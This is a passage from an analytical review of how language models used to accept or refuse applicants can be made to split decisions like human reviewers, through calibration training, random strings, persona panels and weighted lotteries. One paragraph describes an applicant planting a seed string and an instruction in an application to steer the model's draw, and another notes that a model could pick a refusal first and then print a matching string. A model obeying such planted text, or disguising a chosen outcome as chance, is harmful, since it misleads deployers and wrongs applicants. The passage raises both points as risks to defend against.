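The formula has a more serious weakness when a model has collapsed completely. If all ten answers are refusals, each scores −0.6, and subtracting the average again leaves zero. A model whose logit for refusal is 14 higher than its logit for acceptance would produce an acceptance in only about one of every 19,000 groups of 64 answers, and the main training run used 2,400 groups. The model in that run, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was inaccurate but much less collapsed. Asked to flip a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 68%, which training lowered to 4%. Sampling at a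 higher temperature during training might help a collapsed model start learning, but these experiments do not test that.

### What the training achieved

The training set had 80 targets from five families of distributions, such as biased coins and counts of successes. Median excess TV fell from 0.477 to 0.101 on most of those targets, and from 0.483 to 0.161 on new settings of the same families. The hardest test used 100 targets from five other families. In the table, MMLU measures general knowledge and IFEval measures instruction following.

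| Method | Excess TV, unseen families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best prompt | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the stated shares | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The best prompt asked the model to list outcomes with their probabilities, and software then drew from the list. The temperatures were chosen by a search that used the right answer, so no deployer could do as well. Training beat both the best prompt and the chosen temperatures, but removed only 36% of the error. The test prompts listed the valid outcomes, unlike the training prompts. When Arabi and colleagues trained on prompts that also listed them, training removed 24% of the error.

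Training worked much better on forced choices with stated shares. In a separate run, the model was trained on prompts about colored balls in an urn and survey questions from different countries. Each prompt gave at most six options and their shares. On new prompts, excess TV fell from 0.33 to 0.04 for the urns and from 0.26 to 0.03 for the surveys, while the best temperature setting lowered it only to 0.25 on each. On a task absent from training, about the book preferences of demographic groups, training lowered excess TV from 0.48 to 0.15. The best prompting method did worse than training on all three tasks. This run lowered the model's MMLU score by 2.1 points.

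When Arabi and colleagues trained a model on a single target, it learned that target, and its output largely did not depend on the number in the prompt. It was accurate near the trained value of 0.551, but its excess TV reached 0.44 when the prompt specified 0.155. Similarly, if a deployer trains a model only on the 30% acceptance rate they currently need, it could keep accepting about 30% after the policy changes to 10%, or in clear cases where p should be 0.

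### Learning from examples and from human answers

Supervised training also favors a model that matches the split in its examples. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the example answer. If 70% of the examples are refusals, a model that assigns refusal a 70% probability has an average loss of 0.61, while one that assigns it 99% has an average loss of 1.39. In the earlier example of matching a random rater, by contrast, always giving the majority answer scored best.

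In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to draw numbers from 24 families of distributions. One version of the training data gave the correct probability of every possible next token. The other contained only sampled answers, so a 70/30 split would appear as about seven examples of one answer for every three of the other. Both versions cut the typical error by a factor of two to four on 12 unseen families, which included a yes-or-no draw and a choice among six options with stated probabilities.

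The version with sampled answers is more practical for a deployer whose records hold only one decision per application. It performed about equally well, but used about ten times as many updates. General ability sometimes declined, especially in arithmetic, by amounts that varied between models. Baldelli and colleagues trained small add-on sets of parameters and left the original model unchanged. The heavy losses in Arabi and colleagues' supervised run may therefore come partly from its settings, which included a learning rate five times that of their own method and no penalty for drifting from the original model.

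The prompt in these experiments usually states the distribution. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, instead trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the share of people who chose each answer in US opinion surveys, without putting the shares in the prompt. On new questions, the average distance from the human answers, which again penalizes near misses less than distant answers, fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Using one temperature for all questions gave 0.17. Using a separate temperature for each question gave 0.11, but required knowing the human answers in advance.

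Training on one survey topic nearly always improved the match on others, especially related ones. For example, training on politics improved the match on trust in institutions. The side effects were harder to predict. Training on the opinion questions lowered MMLU scores in almost all of the 15 subjects shown. A version trained on short answers from the game show *Family Feud* improved on MMLU, but it cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

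A deployer could train the model on past human decisions in the same way, without choosing p, but the model would also learn any bias in whom the reviewers favored.

### Why prompting worked in one study and failed in others

When Jang and colleagues had gpt-4o name its own random number u, the total variation distance (TV) from a 70/30 target stayed at 0.30. When gpt-4o used a string instead, it reached 0.108 on the same kind of split. A difference in model strength can't explain the gap, because both results come from gpt-4o.

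The amount of randomness the model has to write is a better explanation. A number such as 0.46 takes only two digits, and gpt-4o's values of u barely varied, with a standard deviation of 0.06. In the formula above, such a number acts as a single badly biased character, with no others to cancel its bias. A string gives the model many choices, and the arithmetic mixes them.

Arabi and colleagues put a random string of 16 characters at the start of the prompt for their small model. Excess TV was 0.546 with a new string each time and 0.542 with the same string every time, so changing the string did not help. But they did not have the model calculate anything from the string, and the prompts allowed only the answer. They therefore did not test the full string method, and their result doesn't contradict those in the first table.

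Size alone did not improve plain sampling in their tests. Four untrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters had excess TVs of 0.63 to 0.72 on the unseen families, which is worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's 0.59. A stronger model may still be better at following a multi-step prompt. Baldelli and colleagues used the string method as a comparison and found it can improve on an untrained model, provided the model reliably follows the steps.

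Reasoning alone is also not enough. Without the string, QwQ-32B and deepseek-r1, both known for long reasoning, missed the 30/70 target by 0.30 and 0.26. With the string, the reasoning model o4-mini-high did worse than gpt-4o on two of the three targets in the table. Still, longer reasoning can improve the draw. Misaki and Akiba had a 32-billion-parameter model reason for 512 to 30,000 tokens before picking a number from 0 to 127, and its picks were more evenly spread the longer it reasoned.

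The written calculation therefore seems to make the largest difference, and reasoning improves it in some models. Newer models may do better with the string method because they are better at arithmetic, but a deployer should still count the results before relying on it.

None of these tests had a model decide about a real applicant. A model has little reason to prefer either result of a coin flip, but an application may push it strongly towards refusal. In the published example, deepseek-r1 worked out the result in its reasoning before it printed the string, so a model could in principle settle on a refusal and then print a string that produces one. The deployer can check the arithmetic from the printed string, but needs the full reasoning to see whether the model discarded other strings first.

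### A new string for every submission

Both approaches make a fresh draw each time, so an applicant who sends the same file again gets a new string or a new sample from the trained model. Retrying was almost useless against the collapsed model, but it works again with either approach.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the string repeatable, but it has drawbacks similar to those of a fixed seed. An edit can change the string, and applicants with identical prompts get the same one. Misaki and Akiba obtained varied strings at temperature 0, but only by listing the earlier strings in each new prompt.

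To keep one draw per person, the string has to come from outside the model, for example from a keyed hash of the applicant's identity. Misaki and Akiba tested outside strings with deepseek-r1, using a new one for each call. These improved on plain prompting, though on uneven targets the model did better with strings it wrote itself. The deployer would also have to keep the calculation method fixed, because a model that switches methods between submissions gives the applicant a new draw from the same string. For k7Q, adding the codes and dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 3, a refusal, while the multiply-by-256 method gives 13 out of 100, an acceptance. Once the string and the method are fixed, ordinary software can do the calculation without mistakes.

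If the model writes the string itself, the applicant may be able to influence it, because the model reads the application first. The application could contain a ready-made string and an instruction to use it as the seed. If the model copied the whole string, this would defeat the lottery, provided the applicant could guess the calculation. Influencing only part of the string is not enough when the model adds up the characters, because the total is evenly spread over the ten remainders if even one character is evenly spread over them and independent of the rest. The deployer can prevent applicants from influencing the string by generating it in a separate call that does not include the application.

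The closest test against an opponent used rock-paper-scissors. Misaki and Akiba had a model play 100 games against each of ten strong programs that searched the full history of moves for patterns. With the string method, the model's average score stayed near zero, so the programs gained little from exploiting its past moves. Unlike an applicant, however, the programs could not write anything into the model's prompt.

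## Panels of personas and models as stand-ins for different human judges

A random string or extra training can make one model vary its answers. A persona panel instead varies which judge the model plays, and each judge's answer can stay the same. The deployer describes several kinds of human reviewer and weights each description by that kind's share of real reviewers. For each application, ordinary software picks a description at random according to the weights, and the model decides as that reviewer. The model doesn't have to produce randomness, but its answer has to depend on which reviewer the prompt describes.

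### How the weights set the split

Suppose the deployer of the training programme uses four personas, and each always gives the same answer to the typical application.

| Persona | Weight | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wants relevant experience | 40% | Refuse |
| Wants a complete, error-free form | 30% | Refuse |
| Looks for potential | 20% | Accept |
| Gives the benefit of the doubt | 10% | Accept |

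The acceptance probability p is the combined weight of the personas that accept, here 0.3, so the panel accepts about 300 of the 1,000 applicants. If a persona's answer varies, its weight w counts in proportion to a, the share of the time it accepts:

p = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

If the fourth persona accepted only half the time, p would be 0.25. If all four always refused, p would be 0 regardless of the weights, and TV would be 0.30, the same as for a single model that refuses everyone.

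With a panel, p also varies between applications. When every persona refuses a very weak application, its p is 0, which a temperature setting could not guarantee. However, the personas must not decide by vote, because the two that refuse hold 70% of the weight and a weighted majority would refuse all 1,000 applicants.

### One hundred personas and one hundred questions

Jang and colleagues tested such a panel on 100 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of US opinion, each with five ordered answer options. They built 100 personas, each a sentence giving a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party, in combinations drawn from real respondents. OpenAI's gpt-4o answered each question once as each persona. The average total variation distance (TV) between the panel's answers and the human answers was 0.46.

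They then paired 20 of the questions with each of five personas and ran each of the 100 pairs 50 times. In 57 pairs the model gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer in more than 90% of calls.

Jang and colleagues count this as a failure because survey simulations rely on variation between calls. A panel of judges can do without that variation, since each of the four personas above always gives the same answer and together they still produce a 70/30 split. The problem here is that the steady answers of 100 different personas, when combined, do not match the human shares. On 6 of the 50 questions that the researchers broke down by party, all the personas gave the same answer.

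A mismatch between the personas and the people surveyed does not explain the error. TV was no better, at 0.484, when the researchers drew 100 actual respondents for each question and described them to the model. Asking it once for the percentages, with no personas, gave a TV of 0.22, so the model estimated the disagreement more accurately when asked directly than when it answered as each persona.

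Two-option questions are closer to the decision to accept or refuse an applicant. On eight of these, three smaller open-weight models using personas had average TVs of 0.15 to 0.20. TV tends to be lower with fewer options anyway, and an error of that size would still mean 150 to 200 too many or too few acceptances among 1,000 applicants.

### Shuffling the prompt

Jang and colleagues propose spreading the answers with Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, a method named after the lead author of a 2023 study that popularised persona surveys. For each call, the method picks one of four orders for the answer options, one of three wordings of the question and one of three places for the persona in the prompt, which gives 36 combinations without adding calls. Across the 100 questions, average TV fell by 21%, from 0.46 to 0.36.

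On 13 of the questions, changing only the order produced 60% of the full gain and changing only the wording produced 56%. Changing both produced nearly all of it. Changing spaces, punctuation and the prompt's opening words produced 13%.

The method helped less on two-option questions. TV fell from 0.18 to 0.16 for Llama 3.1, stayed at about 0.20 for Qwen3 and rose from 0.15 to 0.22 for Qwen2.5. Eight questions are too few for a firm conclusion, but a deployer who needs yes-or-no answers shouldn't count on the 21%.

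Shuffling the answer options may add less variation to larger models. Ahnert and colleagues measured how well a model's answers agreed when the options were reversed or labelled with letters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. When the software allowed only valid options, agreement averaged 0.18 for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and 0.74 for those with 32 to 70 billion.

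### Disagreement or noise

When a panel gives nearly everyone the same answer, almost any added spread lowers TV, so the 21% reduction could come from noise. But noise that affected every persona alike would blur the differences between groups, and Jang and colleagues found that shuffling sharpened them. Democratic and Republican personas differed on 33 of 50 questions with shuffling, compared with 27 without it. The gaps between the parties also moved closer to the real ones, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68. In two open-weight models, the pooled answers moved towards the percentages the same model gave when asked for them, and ended up closer to those than to an even spread.

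This is fair evidence that the added variation follows real divisions between groups, but it doesn't show that one persona's answer on one occasion reflects a point of view. An applicant whose file goes to the benefit-of-the-doubt persona might get a refusal because "refuse" came first in the list, which makes the decision a lottery whose odds the deployer doesn't know.

Other common ways of adding variety make personas less consistent than people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared persona answers with US surveys that asked the same people the same questions twice. In one survey, people switched to the other side of the scale after ten days in 8% of cases. Personas run on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B switched in 15–18% of cases when the researchers raised the temperature, told the model that people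 hold mixed views or added life stories. These methods made the links between a persona's opinions look more human, but the improvement disappeared once the personas were forced to answer consistently. The researchers did not test Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, which also works by making each persona's answers vary more.

### Which answers belong to the same judge

A panel can match the share of humans who give each answer to every question and still get decisions wrong if a decision depends on several questions. Suppose a reviewer accepts an applicant only if both the experience and the motivation are good enough, and 60% of human reviewers approve each. Then 60% accept the applicant if the same reviewers approve both, but only 36% (0.6 × 0.6) do if the two approvals are unrelated.

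Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, make the same point with life satisfaction and happiness, which tend to go together in real people. They fine-tuned models on a European values survey and a survey of teachers, then checked the links between answers with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently people answer related questions, which is normally between 0 and 1. For people in countries left out of training, a Qwen model trained on one question at a time had an average error in alpha of 0.49, even though the share of people it predicted would give each answer was close to the real share.

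Their remedy is to train a second model on complete questionnaires and have it generate many sets of answers. Software then changes how often each set appears until the share of each answer to every question matches the first model's. The error in alpha fell to 0.03, and the match on single questions stayed the same. The approach also worked with only 1,000 training respondents, but a deployer would need records of how each reviewer judged several criteria.

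Personas made only from a prompt get the links between answers to different questions wrong. Williams and colleagues calculated how answers vary together across ten demographic groups and compared the pattern with human data. The persona prompts' pattern had a correlation of 0.16 with the human one, while two random halves of the human data matched almost perfectly. OpinionGPT, the set of fine-tuned models, scored only 0.09, even though its overall answer shares were closer to the human ones.

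Bang and colleagues found that personas' opinions are more predictable than real people's. Their opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as in real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The spread of answers within each party was 41–91% of the human spread. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme result on all these measures, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily make a more varied panel. If one label determines most answers, a panel of 100 personas provides only about as much variety as two or three judges.

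Longer descriptions do not reliably fix this narrowing. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), GPT-4.1's answers had a median spread 0.63 times that of humans, even with detailed personas. Some of the narrowing may come from prediction in general, because a best guess for each person leaves out variation that the description can't explain. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) supports this explanation. Its language models had a variance ratio of about 0.85, while a random forest, a conventional statistical predictor, had 0.72.

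Personas work better when they are built from a real person's earlier answers. In the study by Lee and Wang, the correlations between 139 pairs of questionnaires followed the human ones fairly well, at 0.70 to 0.73. A persona's score correlated only weakly with that of the person it copied, at 0.15 to 0.21 on average, though this rose to 0.42 when one model received a person's answers to 14 questionnaires. Jia (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, also used people's earlier answers, with less encouraging results. The overall shares of answers improved, but the personas did not reproduce how answers combine within a person.

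Bang and colleagues instead invent stable differences between personas. Software uses each simulated person's identifier to draw a level of political interest, priorities among six values and departures from the party line, which stay in the prompt for every question. With further adjustments to the probabilities, the Qwen personas changed sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human 8%, and their unrelated opinions were nearly as weakly linked as people's are. Results on GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed. A deployer could give judges lasting quirks in the same way, such as caring little about gaps in employment. However, these experiments all simulate people answering surveys, and it is unknown how well the method would work for simulating people who judge applications.

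### Different models as different judges

The deployer can also build the panel from different models and give them all the same prompt. In *AutoScreen-FW*, Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima (2026) had three OpenAI models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 and o3) rate 1,655 résumés from a Japanese job-hunting site as high or low quality. On 39% of the résumés, one model disagreed with the other two. In each of these splits, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so two models picked at random would disagree on about 26% of the résumés.

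That is a useful amount of variation, but part of it may come from different cut-offs on a similar scale. GPT-5.1 gave the highest average scores for content, structure and language, and the other two were stricter. Xu and colleagues had no recruiters' decisions to compare with, so the 39% could be more or less than human reviewers would show.

Models from different companies are less independent than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information, where k is the number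 of judges and r is the average correlation:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

On two other sets of questions, the nine models were worth 2.4 and 2.5 judges. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8. Adding models barely helps, because the formula's result can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. Models from different families were nearly as correlated as models from the same family, and asking models to reason before answering lowered the figure from 2.2 to 1.9. Adding newer decision models may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models' errors also correlate with language models' errors.

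Kohli is concerned with the accuracy of a majority vote, whereas a deployer who picks one judge per case wants decisions to split as they would among humans. Shared errors harm both. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and in such a case an applicant gets the same wrong answer whichever model the software picks.

### Judge shopping

If the software picks a new judge for every submission, a rejected applicant can go judge shopping, resubmitting until a lenient judge gets the case. With the four personas above, each retry has the same chance of acceptance as a fresh draw at p = 0.3. Barring judges who have already refused the applicant makes shopping easier. Only two of the four personas refuse, so the chance of acceptance within two tries rises from 51% to 63%, and a third try always succeeds.

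Suppose a deployer sends each résumé to one of three models at random, and each model always gives the same answer to the same file. An applicant can then get a different answer by resubmitting the same résumé only if the models disagree about it.

| Models that would accept | 1 try | 3 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 33% | 70% | 87% |
| Two | 67% | 96% | over 99% |

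An applicant whom all three models refuse gains nothing by resubmitting the same file, though resubmitting would help in a lottery that gave everyone a small chance of acceptance each time.

The deployer can stop judge shopping by assigning each applicant one judge and keeping that judge for every resubmission for the same decision. This turns the panel into a fixed draw. Each persona gets a segment of the interval from 0 to 1 in proportion to its weight, and the applicant's judge is the persona whose segment contains their u. In the example, a u below 0.3 selects one of the two personas that accept.

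The judge also has to answer consistently. In the repeated calls by Jang and colleagues, a quarter of the persona–question pairs gave their most common answer in 95% of calls or fewer. A judge who refuses a given file 95% of the time has a 40% chance of accepting it at least once in ten submissions. The deployer therefore has to fix the persona, option order, wording and sampling for each applicant. Reshuffling the prompt on each submission would again give applicants a new chance of acceptance every time they resubmit.

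### A permanently harsh judge

Giving each applicant a fixed judge leaves some of them with a harsh one. This is defensible for a single decision, because everyone had the same chance of a lenient judge and an unlucky u in a plain lottery is just as permanent. It is not defensible if a person keeps the same judge across decisions, for the same reason that deployers should not reuse one draw u for all of a person's decisions. Each assignment should therefore last for only one decision.

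When an application is strong, a refusal from a randomly drawn harsh persona is also harder to justify than a losing lottery number, because it presents bad luck as a judgment of merit. Suppose personas with 90% of the weight would accept an applicant and the other 10% refuse almost everybody. One in ten such applicants would get a lasting refusal, probably with reasons that most of the panel would reject.

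The deployer can avoid part of the harshness by running all the judges on a common set of past applications and setting a separate cut-off for each, so that every judge accepts the same share. In the résumé study, this would offset GPT-5.1's higher scores and leave only differences in how the judges rank the résumés. Separate cut-offs can't help with 1,000 near-identical applications, because a judge that accepts one accepts them all.

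Another option is to give every refused applicant a second judge automatically, so that nobody gains by asking. To keep the overall acceptance rate at 30%, the personas that accept would need about 16% of the weight instead of 30%, because two independent 16% chances give about a 30% chance of at least one acceptance. This gives everyone some protection against a single harsh judge, but 70% of applicants are still refused.

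The deployer could also run every persona on each application, which takes four calls instead of one, or 100 with a large panel. The deployer then knows p, the combined weight of the personas that accept. It can accept outright anyone whom 90% of the panel would accept, and decide the divided cases by comparing p with a random number, without assigning anyone a judge.

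## Drawing outside the model: weighted lotteries and the Swiss unemployment data

The deployer can get a probability p by having every persona in a panel judge every application, by asking the model for it, or by applying a written rule to the model's score. Ordinary software can then compare p with a random number u to make the draw, and log both numbers. An entry might read "p = 0.30, u = 0.62, refused". An auditor can use the log to check that each decision follows from its two numbers, that the values of u are evenly spread, and that the average p matches the target.

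### Asking the model for the shares

Jang and colleagues tested this on five stated targets. They asked gpt-4o once for the distribution as a set of probabilities, then used a standard software library to make 200 draws from it. The total variation distance (TV) from the target averaged 0.03 across the five targets and was 0.01 on the 70/30 target. For every prompt that asked for one answer per call, the average was at least 0.43.

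This result is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt contained the target and the model only had to repeat it. A deployer who has already chosen 30% can enter that number into the software directly. Survey questions are a better test, since the model has to estimate the shares itself. On the 100 opinion questions, gpt-4o's description had less than half the persona panel's error. Jang and colleagues found that three smaller models also improved, with TV falling from 0.44–0.53 with personas to 0.24–0.29 with descriptions. The gain was smaller on the eight two-option questions, which are the closest to accepting or refusing an applicant. The three models' average errors on those questions fell from 0.15–0.20 to 0.09–0.18, so even the best model would accept about 90 too many or too few applicants in 1,000.

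Describing also had a lower error than the personas on the 25 questions where gpt-4o's descriptions were worst (0.34 against 0.49). A deployer therefore has no reason to go back to personas when the model has little information about a group. But the deployer can't tell how large the error is for a new kind of applicant without some human decisions for comparison.

Asking for a list of 20 answers in the right proportions worked equally well, and in five newer models the error never exceeded 0.05. However, the entries are not random draws. Jang and colleagues found that gpt-4o put them in nearly the same order every time, and for a coin flip it mostly alternated heads and tails. If a deployer assigned the entries to applicants in order, people could work out which position in the queue wins. The deployer can avoid this by counting the entries and using the proportions in a separate random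 draw.

### When the description and the answer disagree

A model's description of how a group would answer can differ from the answer it gives when asked to respond as a member of that group. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two for three open-weight models on the World Values Survey and found that the most likely answer differed on 37% of questions. The shares the models described for each answer were closer overall to the human shares than the models' own answers were, but the top answer was about as far from the human favourite under both methods. Asking for a description therefore mainly improves the spread of answers and does little to identify the most common one.

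The spread can also be too wide. On a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (all options equally common), Liu and colleagues measured 0.75 for people, 0.85 for the shares the models described and 0.32 for the probabilities behind the models' answers. Describing too even a split makes a model look better than it is when a population really is evenly divided. Mongolia was one model's second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text in training. Descriptions that are too even also overstate how common the rarer decision is. If reviewers accept 10% of some kind of application and the model puts the figure at 20%, the lottery will accept twice as many as it should. Before the draw, the deployer can compare the described shares with past decisions and correct them.

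Liu and colleagues propose mixing the description with the model's own answer probabilities. Across six models and three surveys, the mixture's top answer matched the model's 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the description alone, but its TV from the human shares rose from 0.29 to 0.34. The mixture helps someone who wants to know how the model will behave, but a deployer trying to match human reviewers would do better with the plain description. That deployer should not then ask the model to explain the result, because a model may estimate that 60% of reviewers would accept an application and still refuse it when asked to decide, and its reasons for refusing would not explain a p of 0.6.

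### Why a weaker claim should still have a chance

So far p has been the share of reviewers who would say yes. When there are fewer places than deserving applicants, the deployer can instead base p on how strong each application is. Jain and colleagues defend this with the philosopher John Broome's argument about claims. A person has a claim to a good if fairness is a reason to give it to her, and the claim can rest on need, desert or merit.

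Suppose two patients with equal claims need the same kidney. A hospital that cares only about total benefit can pick either one and owes the other nothing. Broome holds that the other patient still has a claim, and that simply overriding it is unfair. A lottery gives both patients a chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. If equal claims call for equal chances, it would be strange for a slightly weaker claim to get no chance at all. Chances should therefore rise with the strength of the claim, rather than all going to the strongest.

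Critics object that nobody can measure the strength of a claim. Jain and colleagues reply that every rule for sharing out scarce goods has to measure something, and that uncertain measurements are a further reason to avoid an all-or-nothing cut-off. But a weighted lottery depends on the ratios between scores, while a cut-off depends only on their order. In a lottery, scores of 0.90 and 0.45 give odds of 2 to 1, and adding 1 to both would change the odds to about 1.3 to 1 without changing the order.

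### Ten applicants, three places

Jain and colleagues propose a weighted rule that fills one place at a time. In each round, a person's chance of being picked is their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the pool. Suppose ten people apply for three places and their scores add up to 4.40. Applicant D, with a score of 0.50, has an 11% chance in the first round. If A wins it, the total falls to 3.50 and D's chance in the second round is 14%. The table shows each person's chance of getting one of the three places.

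| Applicant | Score | Top three | Weighted lottery | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 100% | 55% | 100% |
| B | 0.80 | 100% | 51% | 100% |
| C | 0.52 | 100% | 36% | 35% |
| D | 0.50 | 0% | 35% | 33% |
| E | 0.48 | 0% | 34% | 32% |
| F | 0.40 | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| G | 0.30 | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| H | 0.20 | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| I | 0.20 | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| J | 0.10 | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Average score of winners | | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

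Picking the top three selects C and rejects D over a difference of 0.02. The weighted lottery avoids this, but A now loses 45% of the time and J sometimes wins. Brad Hooker raised this problem against Broome, using the example of one patient who will die without a medicine and another who will only lose a finger. In a lottery between two patients, one with a 1% chance of survival would beat one with a 99% chance only once in 100 lotteries, so the unfair result is rare. But ninety-nine patients who each have a 1% chance have the same combined weight as one patient with a 99% chance, who would then lose half the time.

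Jain and colleagues respond with a partial lottery. The deployer gives some places to the people with the highest scores and fills the rest by a draw among people near the cut-off. In the example, A and B get places outright, and C, D and E enter a weighted draw for the third. Their chances are nearly equal, and the winners' average score is only 0.01 below that of the top three.

### The edges of the lottery

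The partial lottery has two cut-offs of its own. If F's score rises from 0.40 to 0.49, F replaces E in the draw, so F's chance rises from 0% to 32% and E's falls from 32% to 0%. Many research funders, such as the Swiss National Science Foundation, already use partial lotteries, usually with equal chances for everyone in the middle group. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) examined review scores from that foundation and two machine-learning conferences. They found that under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points.

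They propose a clipped linear lottery, in which the chance rises in a straight line with the score:

p = slope × score + intercept

The software replaces any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. The deployer chooses the slope, and the software finds the intercept that makes all the chances add up to the number of places. With a slope of 2, the intercept for the ten applicants is −0.68. A gets a 100% chance, B 92%, C 36%, D 32%, E 28%, F 12% and the other four 0%. The winners' average score is 0.72. If F's score rises to 0.49, F's chance goes from 12% to 26% and E's falls from 28% to 24%.

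A steeper slope brings the result closer to picking the top three, and a flatter one brings it closer to an equal lottery. Any rule that limits how much one review can change the chances of selection must give up some quality. Goldberg and colleagues prove that, at a 30% acceptance rate, no equally stable rule could have a worst-case loss more than 30% below theirs.

Comparing each p with a separate u would fill three places on average, but sometimes two or four. To fill exactly three, the software can use systematic sampling. It lays the chances end to end on a line of length 3, with A covering 0 to 1, B covering 1 to 1.92, C covering 1.92 to 2.28, and so on. It then draws one random u and picks whoever covers u, u + 1 and u + 2. If u is 0.62, A, B and E win. Everyone shares one random number, but they do not all get the same answer because each person covers a different part of the line.

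*Improving on a Lottery* (2025) gives practical reasons, besides fairness, for keeping an existing lottery instead of replacing it with a fixed rule. Randomisation can weaken the incentive to manipulate the assessment. It also lets the deployer keep learning, because a lottery admits some people whom a strict cut-off would exclude, and the deployer can see how they do.

### The Swiss unemployment data

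To measure how much a lottery reduces accuracy, Jain and colleagues used Swiss records from 2003 on unemployed people. They imagined an agency with a limited number of places on job-search and training programmes, meant for people who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. The sample was 78,294 people who had received no such help, so the records showed how long each had stayed unemployed without it. About 44% were unemployed for a year or more.

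They trained three kinds of statistical model on 80% of the records and used them to choose 25% of the remaining people. Accuracy here means the share of those chosen who stayed unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predictions gave an average accuracy of 63.3%, about 19 percentage points higher than the roughly 44% expected from choosing at random.

The main partial lottery gave half the places to the 12.5% of people with the highest predictions and drew the other half by weighted lottery from people between the 62.5th and 87.5th percentiles. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points, about 4% of what the models had added. Predictions near the cut-off evidently distinguished poorly between people on either side of it, so the agency lost little accuracy by drawing lots among them.

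Jain and colleagues also tried two ways of choosing whom to include in the lottery. The first was based on disagreement between models. They trained 11 versions of a model on random halves of the training data and gave places outright to people whom all 11 ranked in the top 25%. They allocated the other places by lottery among people whom only some versions ranked that high, giving more weight to those whom more versions ranked that high. The second method flagged the 20% of people who least resembled the training data. Any places that would have gone to flagged people were instead allocated by a lottery in which everyone flagged had an equal chance.

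| Model and method | Places filled by lottery | Accuracy | Same share of lottery places, near the cut-off | No lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, disagreement | 14.0% | 62.9% | 62.8% | 63.1% |
| Random forest, disagreement | 32.2% | 64.1% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
| Decision tree, disagreement | 73.7% | 61.5% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| Logistic regression, unusual people | 1.2% | 62.7% | 63.0% | 63.1% |
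| Random forest, unusual people | 1.0% | 64.0% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Decision tree, unusual people | 3.0% | 62.2% | 62.8% | 62.9% |

In this test, using disagreement between models to decide who entered the lottery reduced accuracy the least. With the random forest, a third of the places went by lottery and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. But when the agency could help only 10% of people, the 11 decision trees agreed on so few that 97% of places went by lottery. Accuracy then fell from 69.5% to 64.6%, compared with 68.3% for an equally large lottery among people near the cut-off.

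The lottery among unusual people lowered accuracy more for each place it filled, because it ignored the predictions for everyone in it. In a second test, on US census income data with logistic regression as the model, it filled nearly a fifth of the places and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 78.5%. A deployer might still want it if there is evidence that the model predicts poorly for people unlike those it was trained on, but the accuracy figures alone don't support it.

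All these figures measure who stayed unemployed. They can't show whether the people chosen would have gained anything from the training, which an agency would also want to know.

### How much systemic rejection falls

Lotteries can also lower the systemic rejection rate, the share of people whom every deployer refuses, as long as each deployer makes its own draw. In simulations, Jain and colleagues gave several deployers slightly different estimates of the same 1,000 people's claims and let each accept 25%. With more than two deployers, partial lotteries that lowered expected accuracy by about 2% cut the systemic rejection rate by more than 20%. In the Swiss data, small losses of accuracy also came with much larger cuts in systemic rejection. Lotteries based on disagreement gave the best trade-off between accuracy and systemic rejection for decision trees, but the best method varied with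 the kind of model and the share of people selected.

A partial lottery can't help people ranked too low to enter it. Suppose three deployers rank everyone identically, and each uses the half-and-half lottery from the Swiss test. Without lotteries, 75% of people are refused everywhere. With lotteries, people in the lottery group have a roughly even chance each time, so about an eighth of them lose all three draws. The 62.5% of people ranked below the group are still refused everywhere. The systemic rejection rate therefore falls to about 66%, and adding deployers could never bring it below 62.5%. A wider lottery group lowers that limit but reduces accuracy further.

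### Where the argument applies

Broome's argument depends on scarcity and on comparing people with one another. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal trials because neither applies. A court has no fixed number of acquittals to give, and one defendant's innocence does not weaken another's case.

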